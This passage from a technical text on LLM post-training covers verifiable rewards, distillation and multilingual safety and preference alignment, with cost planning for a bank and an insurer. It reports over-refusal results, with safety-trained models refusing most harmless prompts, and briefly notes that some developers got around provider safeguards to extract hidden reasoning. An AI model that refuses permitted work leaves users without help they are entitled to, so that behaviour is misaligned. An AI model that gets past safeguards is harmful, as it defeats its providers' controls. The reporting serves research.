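A program can label preference pairs when the prompt contains a requirement the program can check. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A team prompts a model with the full request, then again without the rule about the letter. The first poem will usually follow the rule and the second usually won't, so the first becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. The team stores both poems under the full request, because otherwise the model would learn to start sentences with g whenever someone mentioned a goldfish.

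The program should check both poems, because the model may break the rule even when given it, or follow it by chance when not. If both pass or both fail, the team discards the pair. For math problems, a correct solution can serve as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

The bank could do the same with replies that must stay under 80 words or include its phone number. These pairs cost almost nothing beyond computing, and they come from the bank's own model. But their labels reflect only the requirement being checked, so a short reply that gives the wrong menu would still count as better than a long correct one. The bank should use these pairs to teach specific requirements and get its evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

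### Rewards from a checking program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the program's pass-or-fail result as a score, without preference pairs. It commonly uses GRPO, the algorithm used for rubric training, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose a customer asks for the monthly payment on a £200,000 mortgage over 25 years at 5%, and the model answers eight times. The program accepts any answer that gives £1,169. Two answers pass and score 1, and the other six score 0.

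The group's average is 2/8 = 0.25, and its standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are therefore

- for each pass, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for each failure, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training makes the tokens of the two passing answers more likely and those of the six failing answers less likely. A pass counts for more when passes are rare. If seven of the eight answers had passed, each pass would get only +0.38 and the single failure would get −2.65.

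A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups and learn nothing from those groups, so the team needs problems that its model can already solve sometimes. The score also doesn't show where a failed answer went wrong, so if the only error is a misplaced decimal point, training still lowers the probability of every correct step before it.

A small number of demonstrations may be enough to prepare a model for this stage. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a little SFT taught a 1-billion-parameter model the required format, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. The paper suggests that larger models, which it didn't test, might need even fewer examples.

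The human work in this method is preparing the problems, known answers and tests. Mathematics and competitive programming suit it best, since a program can compare final answers or run the code. Some banking tasks also suit it, such as calculating repayments, extracting a figure from a statement, or sending a request to the right department. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, list financial analysis among the tasks that a program can't check directly, because many different answers are acceptable and the criteria are hard to specify. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* concludes that most tasks still need subjective evaluation by users.

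### From checkable tasks to open questions

Verifiable rewards would be much more useful to the bank if practice on repayment calculations also improved the model's advice on whether to take out a mortgage. This is plausible, since both require working through steps and noticing errors. Cai and colleagues mention research based on the hypothesis that training on many different checkable tasks strengthens general reasoning. But good advice also depends on tact and on knowing what to leave out, and checking repayment calculations doesn't measure either skill.

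The evidence that training on checkable problems improves answers to open questions is weak. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* predicts only that its findings will extend to other subjects with checkable answers, and leaves testing this to future work. The combination of verifiable rewards and rubrics described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* worked better than either alone, which suggests that training on checkable problems doesn't teach some of the skills needed for open questions. A direct test would train a model only on checkable problems and have people compare its answers to open questions before and after.

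Cai and colleagues train reasoning from demonstrations when no program is available to check answers. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic compares this answer with an expert's and either picks which one is the expert's or calls a tie. The critic is rewarded for picking correctly, and the policy is rewarded when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both receive a partial reward for a tie, which keeps training stable when the policy's answers become as good as the expert's.

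RARO was more accurate than the other methods that don't use a checking program, by 13.7% on a number puzzle and 8.2% on mathematics problems. On the puzzle, it nearly matched training with verifiable rewards. Poetry was the only one of the three tasks with no objective check, and there RARO's win rate against expert poems was 19.1% higher than that of the other methods. GPT-5 judged the poems, so this gain may partly reflect that model's preferences. The result is still encouraging for teams that have many expert answers but no way to score new ones. However, each model was trained on the kind of task it was tested on, so the experiments don't show that skills learned in mathematics transfer to poetry.

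### Distillation from a stronger model

A team with few experts can fine-tune its own model, the student, on demonstrations written by a stronger model, the teacher. This is what most people now mean by distillation. According to Lambert, stronger models now write better training answers at scale than most people can, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets of this kind have grown from 52,000 prompts in Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to about 1.2 million in OpenThoughts 3 in 2025. In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, the approach also did well on news summaries.

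In its older, technical sense, distillation copies the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. If the teacher gave "Security" a probability of 0.8, "Settings" 0.15 and "Cards" 0.03, the student can learn how wrong each alternative is, whereas a written answer shows only that "Security" came next.

Both versions can train the student entirely on text that the teacher wrote, so the student never practises recovering from its own slips. On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage for token a_t is

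log π_teacher(a_t | earlier tokens) − log π_student(a_t | earlier tokens).

If the student writes "Cards" with a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is log(0.03/0.6) = −3.0, and training makes "Cards" less likely at that point. A 100-token answer produces 100 such signals, while a pass-or-fail check produces one. The bank needs only prompts for this, not reference answers or ratings.

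The change also affects which answers the student learns. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might produce. On-policy distillation penalises it only for producing text that is unlikely under the teacher, so a small student can concentrate on a few good kinds of answer, though it may lose some variety.

Lambert names Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as leading models trained with newer forms of distillation. MiMo-V2-Flash introduced a version with several teachers, each weighted according to the prompt. Separate groups in a company can each train a specialist model, for instance in mathematics or programming, and then combine the specialists' skills in one student.

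### Self-distillation with a hint

A developer whose model is already among the best has no stronger teacher to copy. It can instead give the model extra information, then train the model to do as well without that information. The coding company Cursor used this method for Composer 2.5, which it built from the open model Kimi K2.5. In Lambert's simplified description, Composer first attempts a task, and a judge model searches the attempt for common bugs. When the judge finds one, it inserts a hint at that point. Training then moves Composer's output probabilities without the hint towards its output probabilities with the hint. Cursor combined this with other training signals, such as whether the code was correct.

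The hint can also be the user's next message, as in the method by Kleine Buening and colleagues, or a correct answer that the model wrote on another attempt at the same prompt. With the second option, prompts without any correct attempt have to be skipped. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses written feedback on role-played conversations. Its method, confusingly also called DITTO, beat GRPO on most of the measures, which the paper attributes to GRPO reducing several scores to a single number. This is useful evidence for open tasks, where a comment can explain things that a score leaves out.

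The bank could give the model its rule against asking for PINs as a hint, then train the model to follow the rule without the hint. It shouldn't do this with fees, because the model would keep quoting the old fees after they changed.

### What the student inherits

Distillation trains the student to match the teacher, so the student copies the teacher's mistakes as well as its style. In the email study, Shaikh and colleagues found that GPT-4 relied on stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well", and participants often changed nearly half of its draft. A bank that wants replies in its own style should include some written by its staff in the training data.

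Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can also make rare facts and styles disappear, a problem known as model collapse. Lambert considers this worry outdated for teams that mix in human data, use several teacher models, and remove duplicates and poor answers.

Token-by-token distillation usually requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the teacher treats "Security" as one token and the student splits it into "Sec" and "urity", their probabilities can't be matched token by token. This is one reason the method works best within a developer's own family of models. Fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers doesn't require a shared tokenizer.

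Commercial providers have stopped returning their models' full reasoning, so developers who want to copy it increasingly use open models as teachers. Some have tried to extract the hidden reasoning by getting around a provider's safeguards, which Lambert calls controversial. Licence terms also matter, as they do for datasets that GPT-4 labelled, so the bank's lawyers should read a provider's terms before the bank generates thousands of answers. A larger open model from the same family as the student is often the simplest teacher, since it normally shares the student's tokenizer and can show its full reasoning, but its licence needs checking too.

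## Aligning a model in languages with few labels

A teacher or judge model is little help if it handles the customers' language badly. Suppose the bank opens in Kenya and wants its assistant to answer in Swahili, but neither its own data nor HelpSteer3-Preference contains Swahili preference pairs. The bank could hope that alignment in English carries over, translate English pairs, use a reward learned from English to score Swahili answers, or collect some cheaper labels locally.

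The right option depends on what the bank needs to carry over from English. The assistant has to write good Swahili. It also has to refuse the same requests in Swahili as in English, such as requests for help getting into another customer's account. Its advice has to suit local conditions too. Advice to post a cheque may be fluent and harmless but useless to a customer who pays for everything by phone. Fluency, safety and cultural fit don't always improve together, and most experiments measure only one of them.

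### Relying on transfer from English

Preference training in English carries over to other languages to some extent. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with SFT alone and the other also trained with DPO on only English preference pairs. GPT-4 judged their answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 9.0% to 17.2% in English, and from 3.7–6.3% to 10.2–11.6% in Spanish, Russian, German and French.

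Languages with less text on the web start from a much lower level. After the same English DPO, the unadjusted win rate was 17.4% in English and 14.2% in Thai, but only 4.4% in Bengali and 3.4% in Swahili. Llama-3 dates from 2024. A newer model would probably write better Swahili, but the bank should check this before relying on English training alone.

Safety training also carries over unevenly from English to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies, most of which attribute this to pretraining. A model that has seen little text in a language represents it poorly, so the safety behaviour it learned in English transfers poorly to that language. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested how models reply to hateful remarks. A Mistral model gave hateful replies 0.2% of the time in English, 7.9%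 in Tamil and 9.7% in Malay, while GPT-4o mini stayed below 0.4% in every language tested.

Adding a language can also damage what the model already does well. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning an aligned model on a new language weakened its safety, even though the training data was harmless. The bank should therefore repeat its English safety tests after training on Swahili.

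A team can transfer safety behaviour from one model to another without further training. In a 2026 study described in the review, Shin and Hwang identified the layers that carry safety behaviour in a model aligned in a well-resourced language and copied them into a model specialised in a low-resource language. The combined model did better on MultiJail, a multilingual safety test, and kept its scores on general benchmarks. This could help a team that already has a fluent but unsafe model, but it won't improve a model's fluency.

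### Translating English pairs

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, tested translating preference data on a scale that a small team could afford. They took 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and had gpt-5-chat translate the prompts and both answers into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. They trained on 90% of the data and compared three methods, all of which also used the English originals.

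SFT+DPO trains on the pairs in each language separately. CLO, an earlier variant of DPO, marks the answer in the target language as chosen and the English answer as rejected, which teaches the model to reply in the user's language. The researchers' own method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO), ranks all four answers to a Swahili prompt from best to worst: good Swahili, good English, bad Swahili, bad English.

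Four ranked answers give six comparisons. Let s be β times an answer's log-ratio, as in DPO. The ranking loss is

sum over the six comparisons of Δ · [−log σ(s_better − s_worse)].

Each term is an ordinary DPO loss multiplied by a weight Δ, which depends on how much the two answers differ in assigned value and how far apart the model currently ranks them. The full CRPO loss adds an SFT term for the good Swahili answer. When the researchers weighted all six comparisons equally, results got notably worse and the model drifted towards answering in English. The order of the answers is debatable, since a customer who can't read English would rather have a mediocre answer in Swahili than a good one in English.

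The table shows how often gpt-5-chat preferred each method's answers to those of a model trained with SFT alone, adjusted for length. A figure below 50% means preference training made the model worse.

| Language | Llama-2-7B, %: SFT+DPO / CLO / CRPO | Llama-3-8B, %: SFT+DPO / CLO / CRPO | Mistral-7B, %: SFT+DPO / CLO / CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.8 / 56.4 / 64.2 | 60.2 / 58.7 / 62.5 | 55.7 / 55.2 / 62.8 |
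| Indonesian | 57.9 / 53.8 / 63.8 | 59.2 / 52.4 / 68.0 | 56.0 / 51.3 / 66.8 |
| Korean | 54.3 / 51.2 / 63.0 | 65.0 / 53.9 / 68.5 | 51.5 / 48.1 / 62.9 |
| Swahili | 38.6 / 44.5 / 44.1 | 46.2 / 43.8 / 61.8 | 28.0 / 35.2 / 50.8 |
| Bengali | 34.9 / 33.2 / 37.5 | 34.8 / 35.7 / 53.9 | 24.6 / 20.0 / 48.7 |

DPO on translated pairs beat SFT in every test in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, but lost to it in every test in Swahili and Bengali. In those two languages, even CRPO clearly beat SFT only with Llama-3. A bank that translated its English pairs into Swahili and ran standard DPO could therefore end up with a worse assistant than SFT alone would have produced.

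Lee and colleagues think that preference training becomes unstable when a model is weak in the language. They found that SFT+DPO and CLO left the probability of the good translated answers about the same as after SFT, whereas CRPO raised it. This fits the known weakness of DPO, which can widen the probability gap between two answers without making the better one more likely.

The size of CRPO's advantage is uncertain because gpt-5-chat translated the training answers and also judged the results, so it may have favoured a model that had learned its style. Belebele, a reading test translated by human experts, doesn't depend on a judge, though it measures comprehension rather than the quality of answers. On this test, Llama-3 trained with CRPO scored 49.2% in Swahili, compared with 47.6% for SFT+DPO. The gap was much larger in Korean, where CRPO scored 68.7% and SFT+DPO scored 57.6%.

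### What translation leaves out

Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, object that translated preference data often carries over artefacts and biases from the source language, so it may not reflect what people really prefer. Suppose an English rater chose answer A because it was friendlier. After translation into Swahili, both answers may sound equally stiff, or A's friendliness may sound rude, but A is still marked as chosen even though nobody has compared the Swahili texts. The label is more likely to remain correct if the rater chose A because B left out a step.

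They instead use translators' corrections of machine translations, which form pairs the same way users' edits do. Their training set has 800 pairs, 100 for each of eight languages. A bank that already pays people to correct machine-translated letters could collect such pairs at almost no extra cost. These pairs would mostly teach the model to write well in the language, because both texts in a pair are meant to have the same meaning.

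The confidence-aware preference optimization (CAPO) loss has no reference model:

−log σ(β · [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] + α · log π(y_w|x) / log π(y_l|x)).

Pokharel and colleagues intend the ratio at the end to grow as the model becomes more confident in the chosen answer, but the formula does the opposite. Log-probabilities are negative, so if the chosen answer has −40 and the rejected one −50, the ratio is 0.8. If the figures are reversed, so that the model prefers the rejected answer, the ratio is 1.25. With α at 2, the setting they used, the ratio adds roughly 2 in either case, which lowers the loss from the start. CAPO may still work, but probably not for the reason they give.

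CAPO did modestly better than DPO. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the average score on a multilingual version of MT-Bench was 7.40 out of 10 for CAPO, 7.09 for DPO and 7.03 for the untrained model. All seven languages in that test have plenty of text online. The experiment also didn't compare translated preferences with those of native speakers, so it doesn't test the objection to translation.

The closest evidence comes from safety classifiers, which decide whether a text is harmful. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, CultureGuard used models to write training data adapted to each culture and native speakers to check it. Its classifier beat others trained on translated English data on non-English tests. LionGuard 2 reports that adding plainly translated data made its classifier for Singapore less accurate. Filtering out bad translations can reduce the damage. In a Hindi study, 40,000 translated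 preference examples that had passed a quality filter worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The bank would do better to have a Swahili speaker throw out bad translations than to translate more pairs.

### Scoring new answers with an English reward

Yang and colleagues avoid translating answers altogether. They take the implied reward of a model trained with DPO on English pairs and use it to score answers in other languages. For the bank, the method would have five steps:

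1. Start with a model that has been through DPO in English, and keep the SFT version from before DPO.
2. Translate a few thousand English prompts into Swahili, and have the model write ten answers to each.
3. Score each Swahili answer as a reply to the original English prompt, with an added instruction to answer in Swahili.
4. Mark the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected, then train with DPO plus an SFT term for the chosen answer.
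5. Repeat with the new model.

The score is

R = β · log[π(y|x_en) / π_ref(y|x_en)] − α · |y|,

where x_en is the English prompt with the added instruction, π is the aligned model, π_ref is the SFT version and |y| is the answer's length. The last term discourages long answers. For example, let β be 0.1 and α be 0.01. An answer with a log-ratio of 15 and a length of 60 scores 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. One with a log-ratio of 18 and a length of 120 scores 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the shorter answer wins.

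The researchers also tried two other ways to use the same implied reward, and a separate reward model trained on people's choices in Chatbot Arena. They checked 100 pairs in each language against GPT-4o's judgments.

| How the answer was scored | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer with the English prompt | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Original answer with the prompt in its own language | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
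| Answer translated into English, with the English prompt | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Separate reward model | 62% | 61% | 62% | 63% |

Translating the answers into English first made the score no better than chance at picking the better one. The model did the translating itself, and a clumsy translation can easily hide which of two decent answers is better. Signs of toxicity seem to survive translation more easily. One study in the review found that translating a text into English and then classifying it worked better than using multilingual toxicity classifiers in most low-resource languages.

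The method improved all three lower-resource languages. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Stage | English | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After English DPO | 17.4% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| After one round | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| After two rounds | 32.1% | 29.6% | 14.1% | 6.3% |

These figures aren't adjusted for length. In the main experiment, on English and the four European languages, the average win rate rose by 12.7 points before adjustment and by 6.0 after, so part of the gain in Thai and Bengali probably comes from longer answers too. Swahili improved least. The method picks the best of ten answers the model writes, so if all ten are in poor Swahili, the chosen one will be too. It can pass on a preference for helpful answers, but the model has to learn fluency another way, such as through further pretraining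 or demonstrations by Swahili speakers.

Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO), introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to safety. It compares languages by the gap between the implied rewards of a safe answer and an unsafe one. If the gap is 4 in English and 1 in Swahili, the model distinguishes the two answers much less clearly in Swahili, and MPO trains it to bring the Swahili gap closer to the English one. This explanation follows Lee and colleagues, who write that MPO works on the difference in this gap between languages. Lemofouet and colleagues instead describe MPO as minimising the gap between safe and unsafe outputs across languages, which, taken literally, would teach the model to treat safe and unsafe answers alike.

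According to the review, MPO beat RLHF and DPO on multilingual safety tests, including with noisy data. It doesn't need newly collected pairs in each language, but Lee and colleagues point out that it relies on outside translation, so the objection to translated text still applies. It also copies the English idea of what is unsafe, and can't teach the model about dangers its English training didn't cover.

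### Local data without pairs: the Singlish study

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) used text written by local people to try to make a model less toxic in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They doubted that machine translation could capture Singlish's fast-changing online slang. They started from SEA-Lion, a version of Llama-3-8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages but without specific safety training.

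The prompts came from a Singapore web forum and local Reddit communities. The researchers put each comment into one of 21 templates, such as a request to continue a conversation. Toxic comments were easy to turn into pairs, with SEA-Lion's original answer as the rejected one and a refusal, written by GPT-4o using a list of harmful Singlish terms, as the chosen one. Harmless comments had only SEA-Lion's own answer, which was already acceptable. Because DPO needs pairs, it could use only the toxic half of the data, while KTO could use all of it.

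Each model trained on 25,000 examples, half with toxic prompts and half with harmless ones. The test set had 12,500 prompts of each kind. A classifier called LionGuard flagged toxic answers. A second classifier and a search for openings such as "I cannot" were used to count refusals. The last column covers TOXIGEN, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

| Training | Toxic answers to toxic prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Toxic answers on TOXIGEN |
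|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| SFT, then KTO on the toxic half only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% | 4.5% |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement in Singlish. DPO alone made the model refuse more than two-thirds of harmless prompts, because the preferred answer in its training data was always a refusal. KTO also led the model to refuse harmless prompts when trained on only the toxic half of the data, so its advantage here came from the harmless examples, not its loss function. A team that prefers DPO could try creating pairs for the harmless prompts by having a model write an unnecessary refusal to each one and marking that refusal as rejected.

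SFT followed by KTO cut the toxicity rate from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83% rather than the 99% the study reports. The 99% may come from the refusal rate, which reached 99.6%. The two classifiers also contradict each other, since at least 8.3% of the answers must have been labeled both refusals and toxic. LionGuard may have flagged refusals that repeated an offensive word. If every refusal was harmless, at most 0.4% of the answers were toxic, and the reduction is about 99%. Having people read a few hundred of the disputed answers would have settled the question.

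Refusing nearly every toxic prompt may not be the right goal. A bank customer who swears at the assistant about a blocked card, for example, still needs the card unblocked. KTO alone had the lowest toxicity rate of the models in the table but refused only about three-quarters of toxic prompts, so it must have answered many of the rest harmlessly.

Lim and colleagues say that safety training had little effect on general ability. SFT followed by KTO lowered scores across six benchmarks by an average of 2.9%. But the score for following checkable instructions fell from 78.7 to 71.5. SFT caused this loss, since KTO alone scored 79.9. The researchers trained KTO at DPO's much lower default learning rate, so KTO might have done better with other settings.

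### KTO-S

During KTO training without SFT, the policy suddenly drifted away from the reference model. The researchers suspected that the cause was KTO's reference point z₀, which rises as the policy drifts. Suppose β is 1 and two good answers both have an implied reward r of 10, but z₀ is 5 for one and 10 for the other. The factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = r − z₀, sets the size of a KTO update. It is 0.007 when z₀ is 5 and 0.25 when z₀ is 10, so the update is much larger when the model has already drifted further.

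Their variant, KTO-S, changes the sign of z₀ to match the sign of r:

- for a good answer, v = λ_D · σ(β(r + S · z₀))
- for a bad answer, v = λ_U · σ(−β(r + S · z₀))

where S is 1 if r is positive and −1 if r is negative. In the example, u is now 15 or 20, and the update is tiny in both cases but smaller when the model has drifted further. The change has a cost. KTO-S no longer requires a good answer to gain more than unrelated text does, because z₀ now adds to a positive reward.

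Training was smoother with KTO-S than with KTO, but the final models hardly differed. Without SFT, 5.1% of KTO-S answers were toxic, compared with 5.5% for KTO. After SFT, the figures were 8.5% and 8.7%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. Running SFT first already prevented the sudden drift, so a team that does this has little reason to switch to KTO-S.

### How accurate the judges are

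All of these results depend on automatic judges, and there is little evidence of how accurate those judges are in languages with few labels. The accuracy figures from Yang and colleagues cover only English and four widely spoken European languages, and they measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. With 100 pairs per language, a measured accuracy of 61% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 51% to 71%.

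Small differences in accuracy matter. If a judge is right with probability p and its mistakes are random, the number of labels needed to tell which of two kinds of answer is better is proportional to

p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)².

This comes to 4.7 at the 71% accuracy measured in English and 19.7 at the 61% measured in Spanish, so Spanish would need about four times as many labels. More labels won't correct a bias, though, such as a preference for Swahili that reads like translated English.

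The CRPO experiment gives an indirect check for Swahili, because Lee and colleagues also scored answers with a version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The reward model's results differed from gpt-5-chat's on whether preference training improved on SFT in three of the nine combinations of model and method. With Llama-2, for example, the reward model gave CRPO's answers a higher average score than SFT's, while gpt-5-chat picked SFT's answers 56% of the time. The two used different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a team's choice of method could have depended on which of the two it used.

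Results also depend heavily on the test. LionGuard marked half of SEA-Lion's Singlish answers as toxic. Hu and colleagues tested a closely related SEA-Lion model on replies to hateful remarks in Singlish, and GPT-4o mini marked fewer than 0.1% of the replies as hateful. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the earlier study used templates designed to draw out harmful answers. Neither measures how often an ordinary user would see a toxic reply.

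Classifiers built for a region tend to do better there. The review describes SEALGuard, which was trained on local and translated prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages and blocked harmful requests 48% more successfully than LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier designed mainly for English. A safety filter that the bank trusts in English may not work in Swahili.

### What the 2026 review found missing

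Lemofouet and colleagues found too little preference data from native speakers and too few tests of culture-specific harms. Most datasets are still translated from English, and translation can change whether a text is harmful. In one study they cite, an open OpenAI model gave Hausa speakers answers that described toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English would probably omit those products, so the model could pass it and still give such answers.

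African languages have the least coverage. The review lists only three benchmarks for them, one of which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. According to the review, researchers have also barely tested the newer alignment methods on them. Mixed-language prompts are another gap. Safety researchers often treat a prompt in two languages as a form of attack, but people in much of Africa mix languages in everyday conversation. A Kenyan customer may well begin a question in Swahili and finish it in English.

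The review covers only studies published in English and found in three large databases, so it may have missed local work. It also repeats the 99% figure from the Singlish study without comment.

The paper recommends involving speakers of these languages in collecting data and deciding what counts as safe. The bank could start by asking its staff in Kenya to write 50 questions that a customer in London would never ask, and to list the mistakes that would do the most harm in an answer. Even an accurate translation of English data wouldn't produce those questions.

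## Choosing a method and testing it with few human labels

Suppose an insurance company has an assistant that answers customers in English, Indonesian and Swahili. The company has $60,000 to improve it and can buy comparisons at $5 each. The assistant writes 500,000 answers a month, and customers rate 0.5% of them, or 2,500.

The insurer first reserves 800 comparisons per language for testing, which costs 3 × 800 × $5 = $12,000. The remaining $48,000 would buy 9,600 training comparisons, but that may not be the best use of the money.

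### Five questions, in order

The insurer should put these questions to each task and language separately, and take to the next question only what is still unsettled.

1. Can a program check the answer? If so, use verifiable rewards, or pairs built by rule if the program checks only the format.
2. Can experts write good answers or criteria? Good answers favour SFT, and criteria favour training on rubrics.
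3. Does a judge agree with local experts on a small sample? If so, AI feedback can supply most of the labels. If not, rubrics won't work either, and the team should stay with SFT for now.
4. Do users leave enough ratings? If so, try KTO or BCO.
5. Is the remaining budget enough for comparisons? If so, use DPO, or RLHF if the team can run reinforcement learning.

Ratings come late in the list although they are free, because customers' clicks are so hard to interpret.

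A program can check payouts, so this is one of the few places where feedback in Swahili costs no more than feedback in English. If a policy pays 80% of repair costs above a $500 deductible, the customer receives $2,000 for a $3,000 repair, whatever the language.

For other questions, claims staff can write example replies or rubrics. If each takes ten minutes, it costs $20, like the bank's specialist comparisons.

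To check the judge, two experts in each language compare the same 100 pairs, which takes 600 judgements and costs $3,000. Suppose the experts agree with each other 78% of the time, and the judge agrees with them 81% of the time in English, 76% in Indonesian and 62% in Swahili. With 100 pairs, these figures could be off by 8 to 10 points, so they can't show whether the judge is better in English or Indonesian. But the Swahili figure is low enough to justify not using the judge in that language.

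If 80% of the ratings are in English, 16% in Indonesian and 4% in Swahili, six months of ratings would include 12,000 in English, 2,400 in Indonesian and 600 in Swahili. KTO is worth trying on the English ratings, after removing those on rejected claims, because those customers may be rating the decision rather than the answer. For Swahili, having staff read the 600 rated answers would be more useful than training on the ratings.

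After the judge check, the insurer can still afford 9,000 comparisons, or 3,000 per language. DPO achieved most of its benefit with about 6,000 pairs on a general chat benchmark, so the money would probably be enough for one language but perhaps not for three.

Combining methods helps most when they cover different tasks or when one prepares the model for another. For example, SFT on staff replies gives the experts better answers to compare. Adding a second method that relies on the same judge helps less, because the judge's mistakes affect both.

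### Three ways to spend $48,000

| Item | Comparisons only | Criteria and examples | A different mix per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge check | None | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Comparisons at $5 | 9,600 ($48,000) | None | 2,600 in Indonesian and Swahili ($13,000) |
| Rubrics at $20 | None | 1,200 ($24,000) | 600 in English and Indonesian ($12,000) |
| Example replies at $20 | None | 1,050 ($21,000) | 1,000 in Swahili ($20,000) |
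| Customers' ratings | Not used | Not used | KTO in English |

Buying only comparisons is the simplest plan, and it doesn't depend on a judge. Local people compare the assistant's own answers, so the labels reflect local tastes. The plan is weakest for Swahili, where DPO on translated pairs did worse than SFT alone. Native speakers' comparisons may well work better, but the model won't learn fluency from them if both answers are clumsy.

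Spending the whole budget on criteria and examples suits English and Indonesian, but not Swahili, where 400 rubrics would cost $8,000 and the judge that would apply them failed its check.

The mixed plan uses paid writers where the model writes badly and the judge only where the judge passed testing. It looks like the best of the three for this insurer, though no experiment has compared them. It also requires building and maintaining several training pipelines, so a team with one engineer could reasonably prefer 9,600 comparisons. Either way, the $3,000 check should come first, because its result could change the plan. For example, if the Swahili judge had scored 76%, the case for criteria would be much stronger.

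### What other teams chose

Airbnb's customer support is the closest published case. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how 40 support agents compared two suggested replies while serving customers. The agents also recorded whether they used a reply and which documents were relevant or missing. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day without falling behind colleagues who labelled none, and the pilot covered more than 5,000 cases. At the insurer's price, that many comparisons would cost $25,000.

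The team trained on the comparisons with ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Updating the models took weeks instead of three months, and annotators preferred the new replies 60% of the time and the old ones 33%. Training on clear preferences alone raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only examples in which the agent had also adopted the reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy was 0.137. The insurer's claims staff could label replies the same way, and whether they sent a reply is a useful check on whether they liked it.

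In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland and Oracle combined KTO and DPO to train medical assistants. They ran KTO first because it could use every judged answer. DPO also needed a second answer with the opposite verdict, so a model wrote one and the team discarded it if a judge did not confirm the verdict. They checked GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts against 200 answers they had labelled themselves and found good agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

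In the main results, each model judged its own answers during training. Meditron-8B, a medical model, had the largest safety gain, with its score rising from 0.57 to 0.81 after one cycle. However, the share of harmless questions that it refused or answered only cautiously rose from 17% to 79%. As a result, its score on the team's overall metric, which gives 60% of the weight to safety and 40% to answering harmless questions, fell from about 0.67 to 0.57.

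Teams working in languages with few labels have also chosen DPO. *JAI-1* (2025) describes a Thai model whose developers chose it to avoid using a separate reward model or generating answers during training. They used 79,811 pairs. Having people label them all would cost about $400,000 at the insurer's price.

*Sunflower* (2025) describes models for 31 Ugandan languages. After further pretraining, the developers ran SFT on translation tasks and only 726 conversational examples. The models translated well, but in conversation they got stuck in loops and made up facts. The developers then used a version of DPO with an added SFT term, on pairs in which the rejected answer contained a false fact or endless repetition. They found this more stable than standard DPO, though their published scores cover translation and general knowledge and don't isolate its effect. The insurer could do the same in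 Swahili, because any fluent speaker can spot a looping answer in seconds.

### Why 800 comparisons per language

In the test, experts compare answers from the new model and the current one without knowing which is which. The 95% margin of error on the new model's win rate is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons. Near 50%, 200 comparisons give a margin of ±7 points and 800 give ±3.5.

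Suppose the new model's true win rate is 55%. To have an 80% chance of telling this from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer needs

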